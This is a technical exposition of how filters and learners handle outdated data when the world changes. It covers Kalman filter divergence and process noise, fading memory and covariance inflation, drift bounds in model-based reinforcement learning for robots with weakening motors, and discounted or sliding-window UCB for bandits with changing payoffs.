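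Hagar works through a simple spacecraft example where the model's error is known exactly. Two craft orbit the Earth a few kilometres apart, and a Doppler radar measures how fast one approaches the other. In the filter's model, this speed is constant, but gravity changes it unless the craft approaches along the local horizontal, and the change eventually grows exponentially. Meanwhile, the variance the filter computes falls towards zero.

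His larger case is a simulated craft in orbit around the Sun, with a weak solar-electric engine that runs continuously. Every 50 minutes the filter receives measurements of the craft's speed relative to tracking stations on Earth and of the angle, seen from the craft, between the Earth and a star. The simulated thrust differed slightly from that in the filter's model. The discrepancy stayed within about 0.0066 millimetres per second squared sideways and was about three times as large along the direction of thrust. Even at the smaller figure, a constant, unopposed push would displace a craft by about 30,000 kilometres in 35 days.

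When the filter did not account for the thrust error, its estimate was off by up to 20,000 kilometres in position and 18 metres per second in velocity, while the error it computed dropped rapidly near the start. When Hagar gave the filter a perfect model of the thrust, the velocity error fell below 0.004 metres per second. The same measurements were therefore good enough for accurate tracking when the model was right.

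### Process noise and the cost of a wrong setting

Adding process noise stops the gain from falling to zero. The filter settles where the variance removed by each correction equals the q added by each prediction, which happens at

P⁻ = (q + √(q² + 4qR)) / 2

For the random walk, this gives P⁻ = 0.01005, a gain of 0.00995 and a stated standard deviation of 0.0998. When q is much smaller than R, the gain is roughly √(q/R), the typical step size divided by the typical reading error. After a jump of 5, this filter's estimate moves halfway to the new value in about 70 readings instead of 10,000.

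The designer rarely knows q. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a recursion for the actual error of a filter whose model of the motion or the noise is wrong. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares actual variances with the ones a filter computes. Such calculations require a true model for comparison, so they are more useful in design studies than in flight.

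For the random walk, the long-run actual variance of a filter with gain K is ((1 − K)² × 0.0001 + K²) / (K(2 − K)). The next table compares the actual and stated variances for three settings of q.

| Assumed q | Gain | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (100 times too small) | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.225 | 22% |
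| 0.0001 (correct) | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 0.01 (100 times too large) | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.224 | 99% |

The actual errors in the top and bottom rows are almost equal. The estimate lags behind the quantity when q is too small and follows the noise in the readings when q is too large. But the stated errors differ by a factor of ten, and only the filter with too little process noise understates its error.

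This asymmetry is a reason to err on the high side. Hagar cites a theorem from Jazwinski's work that the computed error variance is at least as large as the true one if the assumed initial variance, process noise and reading noise are all at least as large as their true values. But erring high makes the estimate less accurate, and the error in the bottom row is more than twice as large as it needs to be, given the readings.

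The theorem covers random disturbances, not a persistent push in one direction. If the filter with q = 0.0001 tracks a quantity that rises by exactly 0.01 at every step, its estimate settles about 1 below the true value, while its calculated standard deviation remains 0.1. Each step is the size the filter allows for, but the steps don't cancel because they all go in the same direction. For Hagar's two spacecraft, whose relative speed changes at an increasing rate, process noise only delays the divergence.

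Hagar also ran the solar-electric simulation for 60 days at three levels of process noise. Around day 10, the lowest level gave the smallest position error. Less process noise lets the filter average over more measurements, which helps until the accumulated thrust error outweighs the gain. The estimates then began to diverge, and by the end even those at the highest level showed signs of divergence. An engineer who chose the level based on the first ten days would have picked the worst of the three for the rest of the flight.

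When the disturbance persists, the filter can estimate it along with the position and velocity. For the steadily rising quantity, this means adding the rate of rise to the list m. Hagar describes studies that used this approach for random accelerations acting on Apollo and for mascons, the dense regions inside the Moon that distort its gravity. In his own simulations, he modeled the thrust error in several ways, including as constant pieces and as straight-line segments. He warns that an added component needs its own process noise. Without it, the component's gain shrinks to zero and its estimate settles on a constant. The filter then eventually diverges again unless the model of the disturbance is exact.

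### Fading memory

A fading-memory filter, an idea Hagar credits to Fagin, directly reduces the influence of old readings. In the predict step it multiplies the variance by s = exp(t/τ), where t is the time since the last reading and τ is a time constant that the designer chooses. The gain settles at 1 − 1/s, so for the random walk a time constant of 100 steps gives a gain of 0.00995, the same as the correct process noise would give. A reading 100 steps old then has 37 per cent of the weight of the newest.

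Sacks and Sorenson (1971), in *Nonlinear extensions of the fading memory filter*, extended the method to nonlinear problems such as orbits. The filter's equations kept essentially the same form, so the method was easy to add to existing programs. Sacks and Sorenson considered it a promising remedy for divergence. Anderson, in *Exponential data weighting in the Kalman-Bucy filter*, compared it with other remedies for what he called "divergence or data saturation". Hagar described one alternative, Jazwinski's limited-memory filter, which keeps a window of recent measurements and discards the rest.

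The two methods can have the same gain when readings arrive regularly, but they behave differently in a gap. Suppose the random walk continues for 1,000 steps without a reading. Process noise adds 1,000 × 0.0001 to the variance. This brings the stated standard deviation to 0.33, which is correct. Fading memory multiplies the variance by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which brings the stated standard deviation to 14.8.

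Like the Student-t process, fading memory scales all the uncertainty by a single factor, even if only a spacecraft's engine is in doubt. Process noise can be larger for some components of the state than for others, but the designer then has to choose more numbers.

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) extends exponential discounting by applying it to the log-likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the observations, and adding a term that pulls the estimate back towards a typical level. The method covers the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the usual models for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. It requires numerical optimization, whereas the Kalman filter has a closed formula.

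### Covariance inflation in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters face the same problem with far more variables. A covariance matrix for a model with 100 million variables would have 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store or update. Many forecasting systems therefore use an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs several dozen forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and calculates the uncertainty from their spread. The spread tends to be too small, partly because there are so few forecasts and partly because they all share the errors of one model.

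Covariance inflation widens the ensemble's spread by multiplying each member's distance from the average by a factor slightly above 1. If three members forecast 14, 15 and 19 degrees, their average is 16, and a factor of 1.1 moves them to 13.8, 14.9 and 19.3. The average stays the same but the variance grows by 21 per cent, so the filter gives the next observation more weight.

Like fading memory, inflation can make the spread too large where observations are sparse. A factor of 1.1 applied over 20 cycles multiplies the spread almost sevenfold if neither observations nor the model's own dynamics reduce it. Forecasters therefore often vary the factor by region. Inflation also leaves a spread of zero at zero, so it does not reveal an error that all members share. Adding random perturbations to the members, the counterpart of process noise, can create spread where there was none.

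### The consistency test on prediction errors

The filter computes a variance for each prediction error, so an engineer can compare that variance with the errors that occur. Sorenson and Stubberud, in *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), show that the prediction errors of an optimal filter are white noise, meaning they average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. In the one-quantity filter, their variance should be P⁻ + R. The consistency test checks whether the observed errors are white noise with this variance.

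After 10,000 readings of the random walk, the filter with q = 0 computes a variance of 1.0001 for its next prediction error. If its estimate is off by the typical 0.58, the squared prediction errors average 1.33. That excess is small, even though the filter's computed error for its estimate is 58 times too small. It takes about 72 prediction errors for the excess to reach two standard deviations. But the errors also tend to have the same sign, and the average of only 12 is two standard deviations from zero, so checking the sign as well as the size of the errors finds the fault much sooner.

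The sign of the prediction errors also distinguishes drift from a noisier sensor, which still produces errors on both sides of zero. A larger R corrects for a noisier sensor by lowering the gain, while a larger q corrects for a lagging estimate by raising it.

The test can detect only errors that affect the measurements. In Hagar's solar-electric case, the speed measurements from Earth contain very little information about motion perpendicular to the plane of the Earth's orbit. An estimate can drift far in that direction without producing large prediction errors. Hagar added the star angle to supply the missing information, and found that without it the estimates often went badly wrong.

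### Choosing the process noise

Hagar writes that when the model of the motion is incomplete, the designer has to guess the process noise. In practice, the designer can base this guess on physics or on the prediction errors.

Physics can help set the process noise when the designer knows which part of the model is inaccurate. For satellites in low orbits, *Orbit Gravity Error Covariance* uses a covariance matrix of the errors in a gravity model's coefficients to calculate how much process noise those errors cause along an orbit. The result covers only gravity, so errors in thrust or air resistance need their own terms.

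The simplest method based on prediction errors is covariance matching, which sets q so that the stated variance equals the observed one. For one quantity,

q = average squared prediction error − R − P

where P is the variance before the predict step. This works well when the changes are large compared with the noise. For the random walk it is hopeless with a short record. The average of 20 squared prediction errors varies by about 0.32 through chance alone, while the q it is supposed to find is 0.0001. Many of the estimates would be negative, and a program that replaced them with zero would restore the setting that causes divergence.

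Jazwinski's adaptive filter instead chooses the process noise that makes a batch of recent prediction errors most probable. With a single prediction error, this gives the same answer as covariance matching, and Hagar notes that one error is not a meaningful sample. Longer batches give less erratic estimates that respond more slowly to change, so estimating the process noise again requires choosing a window length. Hagar also developed an estimator that updates the process noise with each measurement, and reported that it performed particularly well in his simulations.

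Another approach runs several filters side by side, each with a different q, and weights each filter's estimate by how probable that filter makes the readings. Hagar attributes it to Magill. The candidate values of q have to be chosen beforehand, and the computation grows quickly with the number of unknown settings.

A program can also fit q to the whole record by maximum likelihood, for example with the gradient methods used to train neural networks. This method uses the pattern of the prediction errors as well as their size, and it is far more efficient than covariance matching. For the random walk, large-sample theory gives a relative error in the fitted gain of about 45 per cent after 1,000 readings and 14 per cent after 10,000. These figures apply only if q stayed constant. If the quantity moved slowly for most of the record but has recently sped up, the fitted q is too small for the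 present, and more readings from the slow period make it even smaller.

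## A robot whose motors weaken

A spacecraft's Kalman filter starts from known equations of motion, but a robot often has to learn its own from experience. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program records how the robot moves after each command, fits a model to the records, and uses the model to plan movements that earn a high reward, as scored by the designer's formula. If the motors weaken, the early records show the robot responding more strongly to commands than it does now.

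Iten and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically and test remedies on simulated robots and a model car. Their robot works in episodes of T steps. At each step,

next state = f(state, command) + noise

where the state consists of quantities such as positions and speeds. The function f may change from one episode to the next but stays the same within an episode. Before each episode the program picks a policy, which is a rule that gives a command for every state. Afterwards it adds the T new records to its data store and refits the model.

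Dynamic regret measures performance by the total reward lost compared with acting optimally at each moment as the world changes. If the best policy earns 100 with new motors and 60 with worn ones, a robot that earns 50 with worn motors adds 10 to the regret. The benchmark drops as the motors wear, so regret counts only the reward lost by failing to adapt.

### Exploring where the model is unsure

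A program that always follows the policy with the highest planned reward may never find out that another movement works better. An optimistic program therefore adds a confidence bonus:

score = planned reward + λ × uncertainty along the planned path

The uncertainty is the sum of s(x) over the model's T predicted steps, where x now stands for a state and a command together. Suppose λ, the weight of the bonus, is 2. Policy A has a planned reward of 50 and an uncertainty of 1, so it scores 52. Policy B has a planned reward of 45 and an uncertainty of 4, so it scores 53, and the program tries B. If the new records lower B's uncertainty to 1 and leave its planned reward at 45, B's score drops to 47 and the program returns to A. This is an efficient way to explore when the function is fixed.

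Suppose the robot has jumped 100 times at full strength before its motors weaken. The planned reward for jumping is high because the records come from strong motors. The bonus is small, and it shrinks with every further jump, even a failed one, because the variance formula ignores outcomes. The program therefore keeps choosing a jump that the robot can no longer make. Failed jumps add current records, but a model that weights all records equally needs 100 of them to move its estimate halfway to the new strength.

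### The error bound with a drift term

The guarantee for a fixed function, that f stays within β s(x) of the GP's mean with probability at least 1 − δ, uses the multiplier

β = B + σ√(2(γ + d log(1/δ)))

B is an assumed limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and rough the function is, and d is the number of state components. The maximum information gain, γ, is the most information the records could give about the function. For n records of a single repeated input, with k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 1, γ is ½ log(n + 1), or 2.3 for 100 records and 3.5 for 1,000. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows like a power of log n. The multiplier β therefore rises slowly, and the bound usually tightens as s(x) falls.

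When f changes, the bound needs another term. The proof uses the fact that a GP's mean is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes. Each outcome equals what the present function would have given, plus the difference between the old function and the present one, plus noise:

yᵢ = f_now(xᵢ) + dᵢ + εᵢ

With weights wᵢ, which are the entries of cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹, the error of the mean splits into three parts:

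f_now(x) − μ(x) = [f_now(x) − Σ wᵢ f_now(xᵢ)] − Σ wᵢ εᵢ − Σ wᵢ dᵢ

The term in brackets is the regularization error, caused by the pull towards the prior mean of zero. The next sum is the error from noise, and the last sum is the error from drift.

One motor and one command are enough to compare their sizes. Suppose the robot's response to the command was 1, apart from noise, in all n records, and the motor has since weakened so that the response is 0.5. With k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 1, every weight is 1/(n + 1), and so is s².

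| Part of the error | Formula | 100 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization | 0.5 s² | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Noise (typical size) | just under s | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Drift | 0.5 (1 − s²) | 0.495 | 0.49995 |

The errors from regularization and noise shrink with s, so a multiple of s can cover them. But the drift error grows towards the full change of 0.5 as s shrinks.

The same holds for any set of inputs. Choi, Tae and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning a Movable Antenna Without CSI*, give a short proof for a radio antenna that moves along a rail in search of good reception. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the drift error is at most

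√(k(x, x) − s²(x)) × √(Σ dᵢ²) / σ

The first factor is the square root of the amount by which the data have reduced the variance at x. Where the data are uninformative, this factor is near zero because the GP's prediction hardly depends on them. Where s(x) is small, it is near its maximum. The weights that reduce the GP's uncertainty also pass the change in the old outcomes on to the prediction.

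Iten and colleagues adapt their corrected bound from Zhou and Shroff, who proved it for a learner that searches for the highest point of a changing function:

|f_now(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β s(x) + ξ × (total change since the oldest record in the store)

The total change is the sum of the norms of the differences between successive functions. The coefficient ξ grows with the number of records.

### Why the drift coefficient is large

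Stale data can mislead a model by more than the function has changed, so ξ is not always 1. Zhou and Shroff note that several earlier proofs for linear models assumed it was, and that Zhao and Zhang later showed this assumption to be false.

A robot with two motors provides a counterexample. Its forward speed is a × left command + b × right command, and at first a and b are both 1. The robot collects many records with only the left motor running, at the command (1, 0). The left motor then fails, so a falls to 0 while b stays at 1. The robot now collects many records at the command (0.8, 0.6), where its speed is 0.6. If noise is negligible, a linear model fitted to all the records must have a = 1 to match the old ones and 0.8a + 0.6b = 0.6 to match the new ones. This gives b = −0.33, which would mean that the working right motor pushes the robot backwards. The failure changed only a, by 1,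 but the estimate of b is off by 1.33, and the predicted speed at the command (0.6, −0.8) is off by 1.67.

To cover such cases, Zhou and Shroff bound the influence of the old records by adding up the GP's standard deviations at the moments when it received them. With λ as their symbol for the noise variance σ² in the GP formula, this gives a coefficient of

√(2n(1 + λ)γ) / λ

The bound is valid, but it can be far larger than the actual error. The next table applies it to the single weakened motor, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The change is 0.5, so the drift term is half the coefficient. The last column uses the corresponding bound from Choi and colleagues, which has a coefficient of √n here.

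| Records n | β s(x) | Actual drift error | Drift term, Zhou and Shroff | Drift term, Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.495 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.4995 | 59 | 16 |

At 100 records, the fixed-function margin of 0.42 is already smaller than the drift error. The corrected margin of 15 covers the error but adds no information, because with B = 1 the response must lie between −1 and 1 anyway.

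Choi and colleagues say their proof reduces the growth of the drift term, summed over a whole run, from w² to w^{3/2}, where w is the number of records in the window. Zhou and Shroff's regret theorem already had w^{3/2}, multiplied by √γ, where γ is the information gain. The newer proof therefore removes the √γ factor but does not change the power of w. It also measures change by the largest difference at any input, which is often easier to interpret than the norm.

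Iten and colleagues use a constant that is √2 times larger. Their coefficient also contains the number of episodes, whereas Zhou and Shroff's proof sums over individual records. With T records per episode, the same proof would seem to require an extra factor of √T. If the episode length is fixed, the extra factor would not change how the bound grows with the number of episodes.

Even with a tighter coefficient, the drift term would still depend on how much the function has changed, and the program cannot work out an upper limit on that change from the records.

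### From prediction errors to planned reward

A robot acts on planned rewards, so the effect of prediction errors depends on how they accumulate along a path. The proof replaces the model with the real robot one step at a time along a path of T steps. If the predicted average next state at one step differs from the true one by e, and the noise in the next state has standard deviation σ, then a small e only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next states. The expected reward from the remaining steps changes by at most RT × e/σ, where R is the largest reward per step. If the error is at most e at every step, the planned reward for the whole path is off by at most RT² × e/σ.

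If e is replaced with the corrected error bound, the result is

|real reward − planned reward| ≤ λ × (uncertainty along the path) + D

where λ = RTβ/σ, and D is RT²ξ/σ times the total change since the oldest record. This bound is loose as well. In an episode of 20 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, a prediction error of one twentieth of the noise gives RT² × e/σ = 20, which is the highest reward the robot could earn in the whole episode.

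The drift term D is the same for every policy. If policies A and B score 52 and 53, adding a D of 30 makes their scores 82 and 83, and the program still picks B. Because D doesn't change which policy is picked, Iten and colleagues can keep the optimistic method without ever computing D. For the same reason, D cannot direct the robot towards the movements that have changed.

The actual drift error differs between movements, but D is constant because the bound takes the worst case over all inputs. If a motor's strength has fallen from 1 to 0.5, the predicted response is off by 0.1 for a gentle command of 0.2 and by 0.5 for a full command of 1. The robot would learn most about the fault by testing full commands. But if it has used full commands often, s(x) is small there, and the bonus leads it to test other commands instead.

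Forgetting restores exploration indirectly. When the program empties its data store, s(x) returns to its prior value at every input, and the bonus again favours movements that the robot has not made since the reset, including those that have not changed. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in their antenna simulations, where the program keeps the 300 most recent readings. Once the program has dropped a position's readings, uncertainty there rises and draws the antenna back, even if reception has not improved. A program that always headed for the position with the highest score switched targets 4,778 times in 15,300 steps. Their full method, which penalises movement and keeps a target until another is clearly better, switched 298 times, with little difference in regret.

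### How often to forget

Iten and colleagues propose two algorithms that differ in how they forget. R-OMBRL uses resets and empties the data store every H episodes. SW-OMBRL uses a sliding window and keeps only the last w episodes. (OMBRL stands for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning.) In the regret bound, p stands for H or w:

regret = Õ( N √(γ³/p) + γ p^{3/2} P )

N is the number of episodes, and γ is the maximum information gain from p episodes. The notation Õ leaves out constants, the episode length and logarithmic factors. P is the variation budget, an assumed upper limit on the total change of the function over the run. The budget counts sudden and gradual change the same way, so a motor that loses half its strength in one episode uses as much of it as a motor that loses half evenly over 500 episodes.

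The first term comes from having little data. If we ignore γ, the uncertainty over p consecutive episodes adds up to about √p. The run contains N/p such blocks, so the total is about N/√p. The second term comes from outdated data. Each change affects up to p episodes before the last outdated record leaves the store, and the coefficient ξ contributes another factor of √p.

Without constants and information gain, the bound is N/√p + p^{3/2}P, which is smallest at

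p = √(N / 3P)

For 1,000 episodes, this is about 18 episodes if P = 1 and about 6 if P = 10. The table shows the simplified bound for several reset periods.

| Reset period p | Cost of little data | Total for P = 1 | Total for P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 408 | 423 | 555 |
| 18 | 236 | 312 | 999 |
| 36 | 167 | 383 | 2,327 |
| 1,000 (no reset) | 32 | 31,654 | 316,259 |

This calculation omits constants that could change the best period considerably, so the proportions are the useful part. When P = 1, doubling the best period raises the total by about a quarter. Getting the budget wrong by a factor of ten raises it more, as the middle rows show. If P is unknown, Zhou and Shroff choose a period proportional to √N, apart from the information gain. For 1,000 episodes that period is about 32, which gives a simplified bound of 358 for P = 1 and 1,987 for P = 10.

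Even with the best period, the simplified bound on regret per episode falls slowly, in proportion to (P/N)^{1/4}. If the total change P stays fixed, the robot needs 16 times as many episodes to halve the bound. If the motors weaken at a steady rate, P grows in proportion to N and the regret per episode need not fall. At a change of 0.001 per episode, the best period stays at 18 episodes however long the robot runs, because after 18 episodes each new one adds as much staleness as information. Iten and colleagues get an average regret that approaches zero when the changes slow down over time, for example when P grows like log N.

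They conclude that persistent change requires a learner to limit the influence of outdated data. The theorem shows only that forgetting is enough for a guarantee. Without forgetting, their bound is too large to provide one, but a large upper bound does not prove that the regret itself is large. The sensor example is better evidence that forgetting is necessary, but only for models that ignore the date of each record. A kernel that includes time can reduce the weight of old records without deleting them.

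Forgetting also leaves the reported uncertainty incomplete. The store still contains some drift between resets, and the program still plans with s(x) alone, so its intervals can remain too narrow, as they did with the sensor's best window.

### Tests on simulated robots

Iten and colleagues compare their algorithms with SOMBRL, an optimistic method that trains on all the data it has collected. In the first test, a motor has to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, and the model is a GP. From episode 10, the motor's maximum torque quickly falls to half its original value. Averaged over five random seeds, SOMBRL's regret then grows linearly, so it keeps losing about the same amount of reward in every episode, while R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL recover.

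For more complicated robots, they replace the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks and use the networks' disagreement as s(x). Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, take low disagreement as a sign that the model is accurate, provided the networks are flexible enough, and use the model only where disagreement is below a threshold. In one of their examples, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of practice, a period in which its motors would hardly have worn. With a data store kept for months, the threshold would no longer be a safeguard. (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that even without drift, disagreement can shrink while the error grows in models that predict from camera images.)

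In the ensemble tests, motor strength fell exponentially towards a floor, which was 20 per cent of the original strength for HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and 30 per cent for the one-legged Hopper. The tests also included four-legged and humanoid robots. To estimate the best possible reward, the researchers trained a separate learner to convergence at each of several fixed strengths. All methods performed similarly while motor strength was constant. Once the motors began to weaken, SOMBRL accumulated much more regret than the two algorithms that forget, averaged over five seeds.

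The researchers tuned the reset period for each robot instead of calculating it from the theory. For HalfCheetah it is 200 episodes. At the medium decay rate of 0.005, the motors' strength falls from 100 to 49 per cent in the first 200 episodes of decay:

0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−0.005 × 200) = 0.49

Just before a reset, the store can therefore hold records from when the motors were twice as strong as they are now. This reset period still gave good results, which suggests that a complicated robot needs many records and can tolerate considerable drift to get them. The same period would be hard to justify if the goal were accurate uncertainty intervals.

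R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL also use soft resets in these tests. At intervals, the program moves every parameter of the model and the policy a fifth of the way towards a freshly drawn random value:

new parameter = 0.8 × old parameter + 0.2 × random value

Iten and colleagues describe soft resets only for their own algorithms and say the baseline has no forgetting mechanism. Part of the advantage in the ensemble tests may therefore come from disturbing the networks rather than discarding old data. A further test varied the strength of the soft resets within R-OMBRL. Strong disturbances noticeably reduced performance, mainly because they damaged the policy, and a value of 0.2 worked well across the robots. Separating the two effects would also require testing a version of SOMBRL that keeps all its data and uses soft resets.

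### The car

The test on a real radio-controlled racing car avoids this problem. The car has to turn around and park at a target. At full throttle, the best way to do this is to skid into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle drops to 25 per cent of its initial value over three episodes, and the car has to park without skidding. Neither method uses soft resets, and the only difference between them is that R-OMBRL empties its data store every 15 episodes.

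Both methods earned similar rewards before the change. By episode 30, R-OMBRL had adapted better and earned higher rewards, averaged over six seeds. It completed the manoeuvre, while SOMBRL failed to park. Videos show SOMBRL's car still trying to skid after the throttle had dropped. This is the study's clearest evidence that old data alone can prevent a robot from adapting.

However, the reset was almost ideally timed. With a period of 15 episodes, the store empties within an episode of the start of the decay, so nearly every record from the stronger car is deleted at once. If the throttle had dropped at episode 22, about half the store would still have been out of date at episode 29. The experiment shows that emptying the store near the time of a change helps a great deal, but it does not test how well a fixed schedule works when the change comes at a worse time. The researchers also did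 not run SW-OMBRL on the car.

These experiments measure regret and reward, not the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates. Regret and reward depend on the predicted mean as well as on s(x), so SOMBRL could fail because its mean describes the old motors, even if its intervals were correct. In the main simulations, a separate procedure also tunes the weight of the confidence bonus instead of using the λ from the theory. A direct test would compare the true next states with each model's intervals and report the coverage before and after the motors weaken. The theory gives good reason to expect SOMBRL's coverage to collapse, but less reason to expect R-OMBRL's to be right.

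The changes also favour a robot that deletes old records. Each robot's motors weaken towards a minimum strength and then stay nearly constant, so the fixed-function assumption becomes approximately true again and the old data stay out of date. If a fault came and went, such a robot would have to relearn the same movements each time. Iten and colleagues list sudden and cyclical changes as subjects for future tests.

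### Uncertainty in a learner that discards old data

*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an uncertainty estimate helps robots adapt to changing dynamics. This need not conflict with the argument that such estimates miss drift, because the method in effect already has a short window. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy directly, without a model of the robot's motion. PPO is on-policy: it trains only on data from its most recent policy and then discards them.

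PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from each state. In the evidential version, EPPO, the critic outputs four numbers that define a probability distribution over the mean and variance of that reward. The predicted mean is one of them. With a, b and ν for the other three, the variance splits into

noise: b / (a − 1)

epistemic: b / (ν(a − 1))

If a = 3, b = 2 and ν = 4, the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.25. EPPO gives a confidence bonus to actions whose advantage over the policy's usual behaviour is uncertain. The bonus uses the total variance, so it can also lead the robot towards outcomes that are merely noisy.

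Akgül and colleagues tested EPPO on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. In one set of tests, the floor's friction changed every 500,000 steps. In another, selected joints lost their torque 25 per cent at a time until they were paralysed, then regained it the same way. The table gives the average reward during training, with 15 repetitions of each test. PFO is a variant of PPO designed to keep networks adaptable. EPPO's bonus has two versions, which combine the uncertainties of successive steps differently, and the table shows the better one for each set of tests.

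| Method | Changing friction | Weakening joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| PFO | 2,279 | 2,184 |
| EPPO without the bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| EPPO with the better bonus | 2,962 | 2,828 |

PPO and PFO also discard old data, so discarding it can't explain EPPO's lead. But it does mean that EPPO never fits its critic to a growing store of outdated records, which would shrink its uncertainty. EPPO's lead is therefore compatible with the stale-data problem, and the results are little evidence of whether a similar estimate would help a learner that keeps all its data.

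The tests show that discarding old data is not always enough. In one test, PPO and PFO stopped adapting after about a million steps, although they trained only on recent data. A network's parameters still carry the effects of earlier training, and networks that train for a long time on changing tasks often lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Akgül and colleagues argue that EPPO preserves plasticity because a change in the dynamics raises the critic's uncertainty, which increases the training loss and keeps the network learning. If lost plasticity is the cause, it would also help explain why Iten and colleagues added soft resets.

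When the joints weaken, full EPPO beats PPO by 695 points, and EPPO without the bonus beats it by 510. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore comes from changing how the critic learns, without the critic's uncertainty directly influencing which actions the robot chooses. The evidential critic uses a different training loss from PPO's squared error, with extra terms that keep its outputs moderate. The study doesn't separate the effect of this loss from that of the uncertainty estimate. When friction changes, the bonus contributes more than half of the gain, so directed exploration does seem to help there.

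The critic's variance has an advantage over that of a GP with fixed settings because the network learns it from the robot's rewards, so surprising outcomes can increase it. But the critic's only input is the state, so when a joint weakens, it gives the same uncertainty for the same state as before until it has trained on rewards from the weaker robot. Akgül and colleagues did not check whether the stated uncertainties were calibrated, before or after a change.

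## Choosing among options whose payoffs change

A learner that chooses among options sees only the payoff of the option it picks, whereas a spacecraft's filter receives readings whether or not its estimate is right. If the learner's estimate of an option's payoff is too low and its uncertainty is too small, it stops picking that option and so stops collecting the data that would reveal and correct the error.

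Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives two examples in which the payoffs change. A radio device looks for a free channel, and each channel's chance of being free varies over time. A website learns which news stories to show while its visitors' interests shift. Regret again means the total payoff lost compared with picking the best option at each moment.

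### The upper-confidence rule

An upper-confidence rule, or UCB rule, picks the option with the highest sum of estimated payoff and confidence bonus. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the most popular version, UCB-1, gives each option the score

score = average payoff so far + √(ξ log t / n)

where t is the current step, n is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and the constant ξ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus shrinks with every try. Between tries it grows, because log t grows, so the learner eventually returns to every option. But log t grows more and more slowly.

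Suppose ξ is 2, option A pays 0.6 on average and option B pays 0.4. The learner soon settles on A and tries B only when B's bonus makes up the difference of 0.2. If we neglect A's own bonus, which is small because the learner has tried A so often, this happens when

√(2 log t / n) = 0.2, or n = 50 log t

The learner has therefore tried B about 460 times by step 10,000 and about 690 times by step 1,000,000. For each further try, log t has to grow by 1/50, which means that t has to grow by 2 per cent. The wait between looks at B is roughly 0.02t, or 200 steps at step 10,000 and 20,000 steps at step 1,000,000. (Including A's bonus shortens these waits to about 120 and 16,000 steps.)

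This is efficient if payoffs never change, because the learner wastes very few steps on B. But suppose B's payoff rises to 0.8 just after the learner tries it at step 1,000,000. The learner keeps picking A for about 20,000 steps and loses 0.2 per step, or about 4,000 in total. Its observations during that time are the same as if B had not changed, so no analysis of its data could reveal the change.

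The next try of B may not reveal the change either. If every payoff is either 0 or 1, B now returns 0 in 20 per cent of tries, and a single 0 lowers its average and its bonus enough to delay the following try by about 100,000 steps.

A change in A's payoff shows up in the learner's data immediately, but the learner's estimate adjusts very slowly, like that of a Kalman filter without process noise. If A's payoff fell from 0.6 to 0.2 at step 1,000,000, the learner's average for A would stay above 0.4 for roughly another million tries.

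### What a learner tuned to a fixed world loses

When payoffs don't change, the best rules keep regret proportional to log T, where T is the total number of steps. Garivier and Moulines prove that any rule that achieves this has regret of at least order T / log T when payoffs can change abruptly.

A rule with logarithmic regret can try the worse option at most some multiple of log T times in T steps. These trials divide the run into about as many gaps, so at least one gap lasts on the order of T / log T steps. If the worse option's payoff changes at the start of that gap, the change will not show up in the data until the gap ends. For a run of 1,000,000 steps, log T is about 14 and T / log T is about 72,000, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, since most changes would not fall at the start of the longest gap.

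Garivier and Moulines also show that no rule can guarantee regret below the order of √T if payoffs can change. Suppose the learner tries the option that seems worse every L steps. These trials add regret proportional to T/L, and a missed change can add regret proportional to L. The sum is smallest when L is about √T. In a run of 1,000,000 steps, that means trying the seemingly worse option every 1,000 steps, or about 1,000 times, which is far more than would be justified if payoffs were fixed.

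Garivier and Moulines analysed two rules that explore this much. Sliding-window UCB calculates averages and counts from only the last τ steps. If the learner hasn't tried an option within that window, it has no estimate for the option and tries it again. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past payoff by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step, which also shrinks the count n. With γ = 0.999, ignoring an option for 1,000 steps reduces its count to 37 per cent of its earlier value and increases its bonus by about 65 per cent. Under UCB-1, the bonus of an ignored option grows by only 0.004 per cent in the 1,000 steps after step 1,000,000. With a suitable window or discount, both rules match the √T limit up to a logarithmic factor, but to choose that setting the designer has to know roughly how many changes to expect.

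### A kernel that discounts by age

When there are many options and similar ones have similar payoffs, a Gaussian process can share information among them. The algorithm GP-UCB picks the input with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β s(x)

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Its s(x) comes from the usual formula, which ignores the age of the data.

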